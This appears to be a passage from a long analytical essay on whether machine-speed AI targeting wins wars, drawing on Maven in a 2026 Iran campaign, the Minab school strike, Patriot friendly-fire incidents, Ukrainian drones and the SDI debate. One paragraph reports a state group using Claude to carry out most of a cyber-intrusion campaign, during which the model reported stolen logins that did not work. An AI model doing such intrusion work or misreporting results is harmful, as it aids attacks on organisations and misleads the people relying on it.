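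Maven also suggested which unit should attack, from which direction and with which weapon. Since late 2024 it had included Anthropic's model Claude, so users could ask for a list of missile batteries or radar stations ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, tools hosted on Maven can also estimate collateral damage, and it remains unclear how closely people supervised any of this in Iran.

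General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attackers had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 8 April the White House reported more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command (Centcom) ran the campaign, said AI helped his leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". His description is close to the Marines' version of the OODA loop.

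These figures are the attacking force's own counts of the targets it struck. They do not show how many of those targets mattered, or whether the damaged ones were back in use a week later.

### Where the pace came from

The first day was much busier than the others. If it accounts for 1,000 of the 13,000 targets, the remaining 37 days averaged about 325 each. Maven could produce new lists within minutes on any of those days, so a lack of recommendations probably didn't cause the drop. A shortage of aircraft, crews or munitions is a likelier cause, and the opening attack could use weapons and plans the Americans had prepared beforehand.

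Earlier wars give a rough comparison. Just Security cites the air planner David Deptula's account that coalition aircraft struck over 150 targets in Iraq in the first 24 hours of the 1991 war. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes Cooper calling the first day in Iran "nearly double the scale" of the 2003 opening. If he meant targets, the 2003 figure was a little over 500. On these numbers, first-day targets more than tripled between 1991 and 2003, without a system like Maven, and less than doubled between 2003 and 2026. The air forces differed in size and may have counted differently, so this shows only that a campaign can speed up a great deal for reasons other than a system like Maven.

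RUSI's analysts think AI made a difference, since the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* also gives AI part of the credit, but says that using it depends on decades of investment and on skilled people.

The best evidence on what Maven contributed comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Staff once took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. The administration had demanded an overwhelming attack at short notice, so the time saved probably made the first day's list longer. But Maven saved that time while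 planners were preparing the attack, when they didn't yet have to keep pace with Iran's actions.

Planning can matter far more than quick decisions. In June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 of their heaviest bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites in about 25 minutes, and Iran's fighters never took off. A RUSI commentary argues that the decisive choices were made years earlier, in the design of the weapon and the mission.

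By July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that his list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources, cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A faster staff reaches the end of such a list sooner. If Iran had 15,000 targets worth hitting, an air force striking 340 a day would finish in about 44 days, and one striking 1,000 a day would finish in 15. Either way, Iran's leaders would then have to choose whether to give in.

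### Three minutes per target

John Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, published an early version of his argument in April in *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026), and the fuller essay in August. He thinks that the US Air Force has believed since its founding that bombing an enemy's homeland can win wars, and that AI has revived this belief. His examples of bombing campaigns that disappointed include Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He accepts that bombing helped to get Serbian troops out of Kosovo in 1999, though it did the troops little damage.

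He also blames the Air Force's "obsession with high operating *tempo*" for civilian deaths in Iran. His main figure is an average of about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which he says left "just under three minutes" to consider each one (1,440 minutes in a day divided by 500). He gives no source for the 500. The White House total works out at about 340 targets a day, or 4.2 minutes each. His figure may be right for the busier first weeks, or it may include Israeli strikes, which the White House total leaves out.

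Dividing the time by the number of targets is a bigger problem than the figure of 500, because it assumes that one person or team reviews all the targets, one at a time. Suppose 30 officers work 12 hours each and share 340 targets. They have 21,600 minutes between them, or about an hour per target. If three officers must review every target, each can spend about 21 minutes on it. If one general must approve every strike himself in a 12-hour day, he has about two minutes for each. Three minutes could therefore be far too low or slightly too high, depending on how the headquarters divides the work. Some reviews also took place before the war began.

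This objection is weaker against Arquilla's warning about the future. He reports that the Air Force wants to use AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which by his method leaves under four seconds for each. Even if 30 officers worked at once, each target would get less than two minutes of one officer's attention.

Haste doesn't fully explain the errors either. Arquilla reports that strikes hit nearly two dozen other schools and 10 hospitals in the weeks after the first day, but he doesn't compare this with a slower campaign against similar targets, so he hasn't shown that speed was the cause. The inquiry into the worst case gives firmer evidence.

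### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Bloomberg reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, and Klare reports more than 170.

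The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. According to Bloomberg, an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Staff loaded the entry into Maven along with the others, and the resulting list of recommended first-day targets included the school.

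NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the officials had a picture from a different source or misread the one they had.

Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry found several failures. Planners had little time to finalise targets. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, though it isn't clear why. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and Bloomberg could not establish whether one would have caught the mistake.

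Palantir says it is not responsible for the data that users put into Maven, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. RUSI's analysts also call the strike on the Minab school a human error, and in March officials told the New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. That seems right, but relying on software to catch errors it was never built to catch is automation bias, so human error doesn't rule out a problem with how the headquarters used its software. Palantir later added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already found some anomalies.

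The case for speed is especially weak here. By the earlier formula for moving targets, a faster decision gains almost nothing against a building that has stood in one place for years. Speed mattered more for some other first-day targets. The opening strikes also killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, who could have moved at any hour, and the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could react. But if a naval office had been at the Minab site, it would still have been there two days later. The planners could have kept the quick schedule for Khamenei and the missile units and checked the fixed sites again before striking them.

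Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He said that if AI copies what staffs already do, it speeds up their unchallenged assumptions too.

United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the full report until after the congressional elections, even though officials said it had been nearly complete for months. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian deaths in Iran. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

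A mistake like this can also slow a campaign. In 1991 American bombs killed hundreds of civilians in the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, and Just Security notes that the outcry hampered strikes near the city centre for the rest of the war. If politicians respond to a mistake by putting some targets off limits, an air force may lose weeks, even if it saves minutes on each decision.

### Aims and results by December

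The war was supposed to last weeks. Talks in Islamabad in April produced no settlement, and on 13 April the US military began blockading Iranian ports, according to Khaleej Times' *What are Iran's seven conditions for ending war with US?* (2026). In June, Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk's *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported a preliminary agreement to end the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Gulf. The agreement left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks. The United States lifted the blockade for about a month, but the agreement failed, and President Trump announced new strikes on 2 August.

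In November, after the Republicans lost the midterm elections, Trump declared the war "effectively over" while the two sides were still trading limited strikes, according to The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* In early December he said he no longer wanted an agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. The most recent reports are CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, of 4 December, and AFP's *'Break the blockade'*.

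| Aim | Position in early December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missile and naval forces | Heavy losses, but Iran still attacks ships and American forces in the region | Just Security, O'Connor |
| End its nuclear programme | Iran refuses inspections of damaged sites until the war ends, and won't discuss sending its highly enriched uranium abroad | AFP |
| Stop its support for armed groups abroad | Allied groups in Lebanon, Yemen and Iraq have joined the war, and Hezbollah is still fighting Israel | AFP, The New Arab |
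| Change the government (some leaders' statements) | Khamenei's son succeeded him; Trump says he is not seeking regime change | Just Security, IBTimes UK |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz (added during the war) | Gulf producers export about 80% as much oil as before the war, and about two-thirds of it goes through the strait in American-protected convoys | IBTimes UK |

The strait was open when the war began, so the last aim, reopening it, would only undo an effect of the war. Iran now says it will reopen the strait only if the United States meets seven conditions, including an end to the blockade and sanctions. Oil costs over 30% more than it did in February. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the election defeat, which is close to what Mack would have predicted.

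Iran's economy is suffering too. AFP reports that consumer prices rose 85.8% in the year to 21 November and that the currency has fallen to a record low. Iranian officials have begun threatening to break the blockade, and the Iranian analyst Ahmad Zeidabadi sees their threats as a sign that it is starting to work. Centcom said the blockade had turned back 163 ships by early December, though the Wall Street Journal estimated that Iran was still getting roughly $1 billion worth of oil past it.

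So it is too early to say that Iran has outlasted the United States. But the pressure that Trump now credits comes from a naval blockade, one of the slowest weapons in war. An officer who spots a tanker leaving an Iranian port has hours to decide what to do, and the blockade takes months to affect the Iranian economy.

### Why the damage did not settle it

Part of the explanation has nothing to do with AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls the war "an (expensive) escapade for the United States, but existential for Iran", and says relying on air power alone doomed it. Killing the supreme leader on the first night convinced his successors that they were fighting for survival, so they had little reason to expect a concession to save them.

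Fast targeting can use up an attacker's leverage, because a threat depends on damage that hasn't happened yet. A government at risk of losing ten power stations can save them by making a deal, but not if the attacker destroys all ten in the first week. Just Security argues that the Americans lost much of their leverage by hitting the most valuable targets before any bargaining began. An air force might still quickly hit targets it needs to destroy for military reasons, such as missile launchers, but if it wants a deal, it has a reason to go slowly with everything else.

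There was also no ground force ready to exploit the confusion after the opening attack. Just Security's analysis accepts that the attack "clearly unfolded inside Iran's OODA loop" and that Iran's commanders were off balance. In 2003, American columns were already driving towards Baghdad while Iraqi headquarters were in that state. Without a ground invasion in 2026, the Iranians had time to recover, and the later pattern of strikes and pauses gave them more. This fits Boyd's theory, since he expected a force to keep presenting its enemy with new problems, but faster targeting decisions would not have supplied a ground force.

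Iran also moved the contest to the strait, where American air power counted for less. Shipping companies stay away if they think their ships might be hit, and even a small arsenal can make them think so. Suppose an owner would earn $5 million from a voyage but lose a ship and cargo worth $150 million if a missile or mine struck. On money alone, the voyage is worth making only if the risk is below about 3.3%. If Iran's full arsenal would hit one ship in ten, destroying 60% of it lowers the risk to 4%, and the owner still keeps the ship in port. Destroying 80% lowers it to 2%, which makes the voyage worthwhile. Thousands of successful strikes may therefore have no effect on trade until the risk falls below the owner's threshold, and Iran can raise the risk again because mines and small boats are cheap to replace.

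The same calculation explains why American convoys worked. They cut the risk to each ship without finding every launcher, and in the autumn they brought Gulf oil shipments back to pre-war levels, according to The New Arab. Iran responded with a record number of attacks on ships in October. The maritime analysts Kpler counted at least 19 more between 1 and 27 November.

American military leaders had foreseen that Iran might close the strait, and Just Security reports that politicians rejected the warning. No recommendation from Maven could have corrected that, because the politicians had misjudged how Iran would respond to the whole war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He worries that counting strikes drew attention away from what they would achieve.

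A supporter of machine speed can fairly reply that a slower campaign with the same aims would probably have failed as well. Nothing in the war suggests that Iran would have surrendered if American officers had taken longer over each target. The war does show that deciding quickly wasn't enough, which weakens the claim that speed wins much more than the claim that it helps.

### What the speed may have prevented

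The defenders' best argument is that fast targeting reduced the number of missiles Iran fired. Klare reports that American officials saw Maven's speed as a way to disable Iranian forces quickly and keep striking so that they could not rebuild. Fewer enemy launches mean fewer deaths among American troops and in the countries that host them, and so more time before the public at home loses patience. In terms of Mack's argument, this could improve the ratio of losses.

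Destroying launchers twice as fast could halve the number of missiles an enemy fires. Suppose Iran starts with 200 launchers that each fire once a day, and the Americans destroy 10% of the remaining launchers each day. Iran would fire about 2,000 missiles before losing its last launcher. If the Americans destroyed 20% a day, it would fire about 1,000. The first days matter most because Iran has the most launchers then.

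Faster decisions would double the rate only if slow decisions were the limit on the hunt for launchers. In the earlier example of the battery and its drone, deciding ten times faster let the crews strike only 1.29 times as fast. If the hunt sped up by the same factor, Iran would still fire about 1,550 missiles. An aircraft already overhead when a launcher leaves its tunnel might save more lives than faster decisions at headquarters.

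Iran's launch rate is also hard to interpret. A government that expects a long war has good reason to save its missiles, and launches would fall whether its launchers were wrecked or hidden. The White House's total counts targets struck, so it doesn't show which happened. Just Security says American forces gained control of Iranian airspace very quickly, which must have protected their aircrews. It also notes that stocks of munitions and of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming ones, had run low by August. That suggests Iranian fire remained heavy enough to be a problem for months.

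Even if the speed saved many lives at first, that wouldn't make it necessary to remove human approval. According to Bloomberg, the large time savings came from speeding up the clerical work of assembling target lists, and people kept the final decision. The officers who approved the strike on Minab would have needed only a little more time, or one more colleague, to make that decision better.

### Gaza

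Israel used AI to find targets on a large scale before the United States did. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said in 2023 that the army had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 fighting a machine had produced 100 in a day. If the machine could sustain that rate for a year, it would produce 730 times as many targets.

Strikes rose much less. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that the IDF had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its war against Hamas, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. The daily rate rose about fourfold, from roughly 110 to about 430. Kochavi's figures and the IDF's measure different things, and the 2023 war was much larger, but they fit the earlier example of an army with more targets than shells.

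Accounts differ on how carefully officers checked the targets. The report of 20-second reviews comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which in April 2024 quoted Israeli intelligence officers who had used Lavender. It also reported that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The IDF denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Arquilla says that officers clearly tend to defer to the software, but he offers no evidence from inside the Israeli headquarters.

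Israel's government said it was fighting to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force and to bring home the hostages taken on 7 October 2023. In two years of war, Israeli troops rescued eight hostages alive, while negotiated exchanges freed well over a hundred. By the time the ceasefire took effect in October 2025, Hamas had lost most of its senior commanders, and tens of thousands of people in Gaza were dead, many of them children. Within days, Hamas gunmen were back on the streets in the areas Israeli troops had left.

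## Where does reaction time decide, and does that justify wider AI authority?

A headquarters running a bombing campaign can usually take a few more minutes to check a target, but the crew of a ship under missile attack can't. The case for machine speed is strongest in fights like the ship's, and few sceptics deny that machines sometimes have to act before a person could.

### A missile 20 miles from the ship

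A ship's radar can't detect missiles that skim the waves until they are fairly close, because the horizon hides them. War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning* compares how long two kinds take to cover 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres). The subsonic Exocets that hit the American frigate Stark in 1987 took almost two minutes. A Kalibr, a missile in Russian and Chinese service that speeds up to Mach 3 before impact, would take 45 seconds.

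Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ship's interceptors fly at one kilometre a second, and that the crew needs 20 seconds before each shot to check the track or see whether the last shot missed. The crew gets three shots at the Exocet but only one at the faster missile, which would hit the ship before they could fire again. Software that needs five seconds gets three shots at the faster missile. If each shot has a 70% chance of hitting, the software stops the faster missile 97% of the time and the crew 70%. Firing two interceptors at once would raise the crew's chance to 91%, but the ship would run out sooner.

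Ships therefore carry a last defence that needs no permission for each shot. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a missile fired by the Houthis, Yemen's Iran-backed rebels, after it came within a nautical mile of the ship (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). An ordinary cruise missile covers that distance in under seven seconds. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text, explains that Phalanx searches for targets, tracks them, judges the threat, fires and checks the result by itself, while an operator can break off the engagement.

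Crews can sometimes decide very quickly too. Commander Jeremy Robertson's destroyer, USS Carney, engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during its 2023–2024 deployment. He said his crew had between nine and 20 seconds "from start to finish" against ballistic missiles (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time they had to judge whether the missile was coming at them and whether they could reach it, and make sure nobody was out on deck. He also said the crew were following "pre-planned responses" (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*), so they had done much of their thinking before the missile appeared. Robertson declined to say which weapons he used, which makes it hard to tell how much the ship's computers did.

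Some other fights are just as short. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, by the US Navy's Kunstmann (2025), describes a land version of Phalanx for use against rockets, shells and mortar bombs, and a mortar bomb may be in the air for less than half a minute. Some radars change frequency between pulses, within thousandths of a second, so a jammer has to follow them without human input. The Link 16 air combat trials showed how much pilots gain from a few seconds, though they still chose when to shoot.

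### The last few hundred metres of a drone's flight

Most small attack drones have a pilot who steers by watching the drone's camera over a radio link. The vehicle under attack often carries a jammer, so the link fails as the drone gets close. Suppose it fails 300 metres out, with the drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour and a lorry driving at 36. The drone needs 11 seconds to arrive, and by then the lorry has moved more than 100 metres. The pilot can't correct the course, but onboard software that has locked on to the lorry's image can.

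Jamming is a strong reason to give drones autonomy, but it has little to do with speed. Even a pilot who could decide instantly would miss, because no command gets through. The drone would not need autonomy if the link held, and some crews now get round jamming by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control all the way.

Ukraine has taken up this kind of guidance quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI could steer some drones over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, but that only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. According to Trench Art, it spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says strikes with AI-guided drones have risen tenfold this year (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year,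 MoD Says*). If one strike in 200 used such guidance in January, a tenfold rise would make it one in 20.

AI guidance seems to work well, though most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the war. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot says he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian technical channel that puts the success rate of the Hornet, a partly AI-guided Ukrainian drone, above 80%. A Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate the drone's success, but outsiders can't check how it counted. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and his co-authors, lists greater autonomy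 among the innovations that reversed Russia's recent gains, along with longer range and success in the Black Sea.

In nearly all of these strikes a person still chooses what to attack. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, writes that pilots fly the drones by hand until the final approach, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is probably not what armies want. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI does specific tasks, such as recognising or tracking a target, but typically doesn't find, select and attack one independently. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own may make an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

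President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as next year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### Intruders in a network

Less of the sceptics' argument about supply applies to computer networks, because nothing has to be moved by lorry or through mud. A hacker who gets into one computer usually tries to reach others before anyone notices. The security company CrowdStrike reported that criminals took 48 minutes on average to do this in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who has to open an alert, read it and ring the computer's owner can't beat 27 seconds, but software that cuts the computer off from the network can. If the software is wrong, an employee loses her connection for an hour, so the mistake does little harm and is easy to undo.

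AI has also taken over much of the attacker's work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had breached a few. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and made thousands of requests, often several a second. Claude also reported obtaining login details that turned out not to work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account.

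If the account is right, people still made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking in. Six approvals of ten minutes each would add an hour to an operation lasting days. The attackers therefore got most of the benefit of machine speed while making the main decisions themselves, and an army running such an operation could do the same.

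Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI to be in cyber operations. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he pointed to the Conficker worm, which had spread by itself across the internet years earlier. People wrote each new version, and investigators could study each one before the next appeared. Malware that adapted itself to each network would be much harder to stop, and perhaps hard even for its makers to call back.

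### What a person settles first

The gun, the guided drone and the network defence all act without waiting for human approval, but each has narrow authority. The table compares two of them with the much wider authority that the machine-speed premise would eventually require. No armed force is known to have given software that wider authority, shown in the last column.

| | Ship's close-in gun | Jammed drone | Software running a strike campaign |
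|---|---|---|---|
| What a person settles first | When to switch it on | Which vehicle to hit, or roughly where | The aims of the campaign and perhaps some forbidden places |
| What the software settles | Whether a fast object near the ship is a threat | How to steer for the last few hundred metres | What counts as a target, and when to hit it |
| Could a person act in time? | Often not | No, the link is down | Usually |
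| When people notice a mistake | Within minutes | Within minutes | Perhaps weeks later |

A War on the Rocks essay on AI targeting calls automated air defence the closest precedent, but says it works only in a narrow range of conditions, using parameters that people set in advance. Among British targeting staff, the essay says, a legal adviser asks whether they could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks whether they should. Its example is a commander responsible for many coalition deaths who is also in secret ceasefire talks. The strike would be lawful but would probably end the talks.

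A ship's crew has little reason to debate whether to shoot down an incoming missile, and software can make that decision almost entirely from the missile's speed, height and direction. A commander deciding whether to attack may need to know about ceasefire talks, which a drone's camera can't show. Decades of success with Phalanx, an automated ship-defence gun, are therefore good evidence that machines can intercept missiles but very weak evidence that they can make a commander's decisions.

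Supporters of wider authority can reply that there is no sharp line between the two. An army could let a drone lock on from 500 metres, then from two kilometres, and then let it search a stretch of front where no civilians remain. Each step seems small, but the area grows quickly. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers less than one square kilometre, and one with a radius of ten kilometres covers 314. The pilot can see most of the small circle, but for the large one he has to rely on reports, which may be days old, that only the enemy is there.

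Settling authority beforehand can still remove a lot of delay. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli makes this case with Midnight Hammer, the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. Planners had tested the bomb and matched the number of bombs to the depth of each site, so the lead pilot over Fordow had none of those choices left to make. Oktenli notes that this was a scripted strike, not delegated authority in the usual sense, in which a commander on the spot uses discretion within set limits. In both cases, though, people exercise their judgement when they have time for it.

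He answers two objections. The first is that Midnight Hammer was an easier problem than the 2026 campaign, because planners had watched a few fixed sites for years. He agrees, but says that the school at Minab was not a hard target either, and that no step required anyone to check whether the old data was still accurate. The second is that armies can't script most combat. He accepts this too, and asks only for some point, before the force acts, at which other people can check who authorised the strike and whether the data is current. NATO also needs such a point, because an allied officer can't refuse to take part in a strike that breaks his country's rules unless he has a chance to see it first.

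The strike on the school in Minab complicates his argument because it was also decided in advance, from a target list that staff prepared before the war began. Deciding early removes delay whether the decision is good or bad. Midnight Hammer differed because its plan was checked. That plan also met no surprises, because Iran's fighters stayed on the ground.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Limits set in advance can also be unsuited to the fight that happens. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, which fires only if a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, which fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, says in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot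 operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it. Hawley warned about this trust in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. They fired, and both airmen aboard died. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Its pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

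After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone could check a target before the system fired. In early April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The Army had added a human check, but the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would let the launchers fire.

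The automatic mode was also built for very different conditions from those over Iraq. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two of those flights were shot down, an error rate of one in 20,500. At the same rate, a war with 4,100 friendly flights and 900 incoming missiles would probably have produced no friendly shootdowns, and people would have called the automatic mode a success.

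British investigators concluded that the Tornado's identification signal had malfunctioned, according to The National Interest's *U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles*, while an unofficial account blamed the Patriot. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the failures to how the Pentagon bought the system. The Patriot had already misread identification signals in training exercises, but engineers heard from soldiers only when it was too late to change the design. If that is right, better development could have prevented some of the deaths, which gives some support to the case for more automation.

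Hawley thinks systems like Patriot need near-autonomy against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive at once that people can't cope. But he considers it unreasonable to expect a person to watch a reliable machine for months and then step in correctly within a minute. In his experience, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

The accidents also made Patriot slower. After the F-18 was shot down, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

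A person in the loop doesn't prevent such accidents either. According to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, though both aviators survived. In 1988, about four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on the Vincennes's radar and the crew's decision to fire. *Machine Failing* points out that their displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for adding that information years earlier. With it, four minutes might have been enough time for the crew to avoid the mistake.

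### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, known as Star Wars, would have gone much further than Patriot. Computers were to detect a Soviet nuclear attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons, some of them in space, against the warheads. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recalls that the planners justified automation by how fast the system would have to decide. David Parnas thought that nobody could test such software before a war, and in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) he also objected to the speed itself.

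He expected the battle to last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for people to intervene or for programmers to repair anything. The programs would have to meet strict deadlines. Engineers normally guarantee this by working out the heaviest possible load in advance, but nobody could say how many warheads and decoys would come. Software can cope with broken parts if the breakdowns are rare, unconnected and of a kind engineers have seen before, but an enemy attacking the system would break many parts at once, in new ways. The lack of time that made automation necessary also removed the usual ways of making software reliable.

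Parnas didn't think AI would help. The AI of his day mostly copied rules from human experts, and he doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Today's systems learn from examples instead. That meets his objection if the examples exist, but an enemy has every reason to hide his best decoys until the war.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with Parnas. In *Computing for SDI* (1985) he wrote that no law of computer science stops people from verifying even the most complex program. He was right about that, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Parnas objected that nobody knew enough about the attack to write a specification they could trust.

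Missile defence has improved more in the forty years since than his readers might have expected. Ships like the Carney do shoot down ballistic missiles, but their crews faced only a few at a time, and engineers had decades to improve the software between fights. Defence against a large nuclear attack would also have to be far more reliable. A system that stops 95% of what it engages would let through two or three of the Carney's 51 targets, but 250 of 5,000 nuclear warheads.

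### Faster and worse

Robert Work, NSCAI's vice chair, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster". That is still the hardest question for anyone who wants to keep AI authority narrow.

Whether reaction time justifies wider AI authority depends on the fight. In ship defence, or against targets that move every few minutes, a fast, careless opponent may well beat a slow, careful one, and an army would be foolish not to automate its own reply. In the earlier illustration, the slower, more accurate staff did better against targets that stayed put for an hour.

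A country can also try to deceive a rival instead of copying it, and a rival whose machines act quickly on bad judgement is a good target. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, each far more expensive than a decoy. People probably approved those strikes, and a machine that approved them faster would have given Russia less time to notice the trick.

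But governments don't know in advance which kind of war they will fight, and this is how a mistaken belief can do real damage. Suppose that a country's general staff values winning a war at 100 points, puts its chance at 50% if both sides decide equally fast, and believes that the faster side's chance rises to 70%. Removing human approval makes its forces faster but costs five points in accidents. This is what the general staff thinks each choice is worth:

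| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| We keep approval | 50 | 30 |
| We remove approval | 65 | 45 |

Removing approval looks better in both columns. If the rival's general staff reasons the same way, both sides remove it and each ends up with 45 points instead of 50. If they are right that speed gives an advantage, this is the familiar trap of an arms race. If speed changes nothing, each side still loses five points that it could have kept by retaining approval, whatever the other did.

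On these numbers, removing approval is worth it if the general staff thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the speed theory is right. An officer who doubts the theory could still recommend the change as insurance. With a more realistic estimate of the harm from accidents, such as 15 points, the general staff would need to be more than 75% sure.

There are few chances in peacetime to find out who is right. Scharre told Rodriguez that governments can count each other's tanks and aircraft but can't easily compare algorithms without fighting. Each side may also treat the other's preparations as evidence that speed wins. If Russian planners stop requiring human approval because American officials keep saying that speed wins, the Americans can cite the Russian decision as proof.

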